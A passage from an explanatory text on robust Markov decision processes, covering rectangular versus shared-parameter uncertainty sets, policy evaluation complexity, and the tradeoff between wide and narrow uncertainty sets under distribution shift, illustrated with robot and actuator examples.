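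The equivalence makes problems with r-rectangular sets easy to solve, and some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal. These results fail if rewards depend on the next state. Evaluating one policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and a policy with memory can do better than every stationary one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33, while a policy with memory guarantees about −2.66. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines shared factors at some states with s-rectangular uncertainty at the rest. Grand-Clément's notes show that, for policy evaluation, this combination is also equivalent to a larger rectangular set.

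Shared structure can still help earlier, when the designer estimates the set. Schnitzer and colleagues solved only problems with rectangular sets, but they first used shared parameters to shrink those sets. In a betting game with two unknown parameters, the range for the optimal policy's expected reward was 14.4 to 65.3 with plain intervals, and 25.8 to 28.7 with the same data and the shared parameters. If the width of such a range shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, plain intervals would need about 300 times as many runs to match this. When the agent chose its own runs during learning, the tightest sets improved sample efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

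### Wide sets or narrow ones

These methods for shrinking the set all assume that the data come from the environment where the policy will run. Suppose the ramp trials took place on dry days, but the robot runs in the wet, where the true success rate is 0.5. After 100 dry trials, the robust method gives a worst-case average return of 7.64, but the robot's actual average is 5. After 10,000 dry trials, the worst-case figure rises to 8.86 while the actual average stays at 5. The extra data has made the error larger, and nothing in training would reveal it.

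The main argument for wide sets is that a narrow set can fail without warning. The 2025 tests by As and colleagues support this, since domain randomization met its safety budget in simulation but not on the real machines. A narrow set does sometimes give a warning, because if the data rule out every parameter value in it, the empty set can reveal that the model is wrong. But that check only works on data from the target environment, so it wouldn't help a robot that had never operated in rain.

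The argument against a very wide set is that it makes the policy worse in all the conditions it is likely to meet. Derman and colleagues' rover and the grid world that Schott and colleagues studied in 2026 are extreme cases. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) lists a "robustness-precision tradeoff" in domain randomization among the practical matters of training robots.

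But a wide set sometimes reduces performance only slightly, as in the 2025 experiments on linear control and the data-centre problem that Engelen and colleagues studied in 2026. A wide set reduces performance substantially when the best action differs among its members, and the number of members matters much less.

Engelen and colleagues' actuator has this property because a calibration c that doesn't match the unknown slip p lowers the success probability by (p − c)². A designer chooses c = 1/8 when considering slips from 0 to 1/4, and c = 1/2 when considering slips from 0 to 1.

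| True slip | Loss with the narrow set | Loss with the wide set |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

If these are the only two possibilities, the wide set gives the better average only when the larger slip is more than about 21 per cent likely. That probability can't be estimated from data collected in the usual environment, because the data don't include the conditions it concerns.
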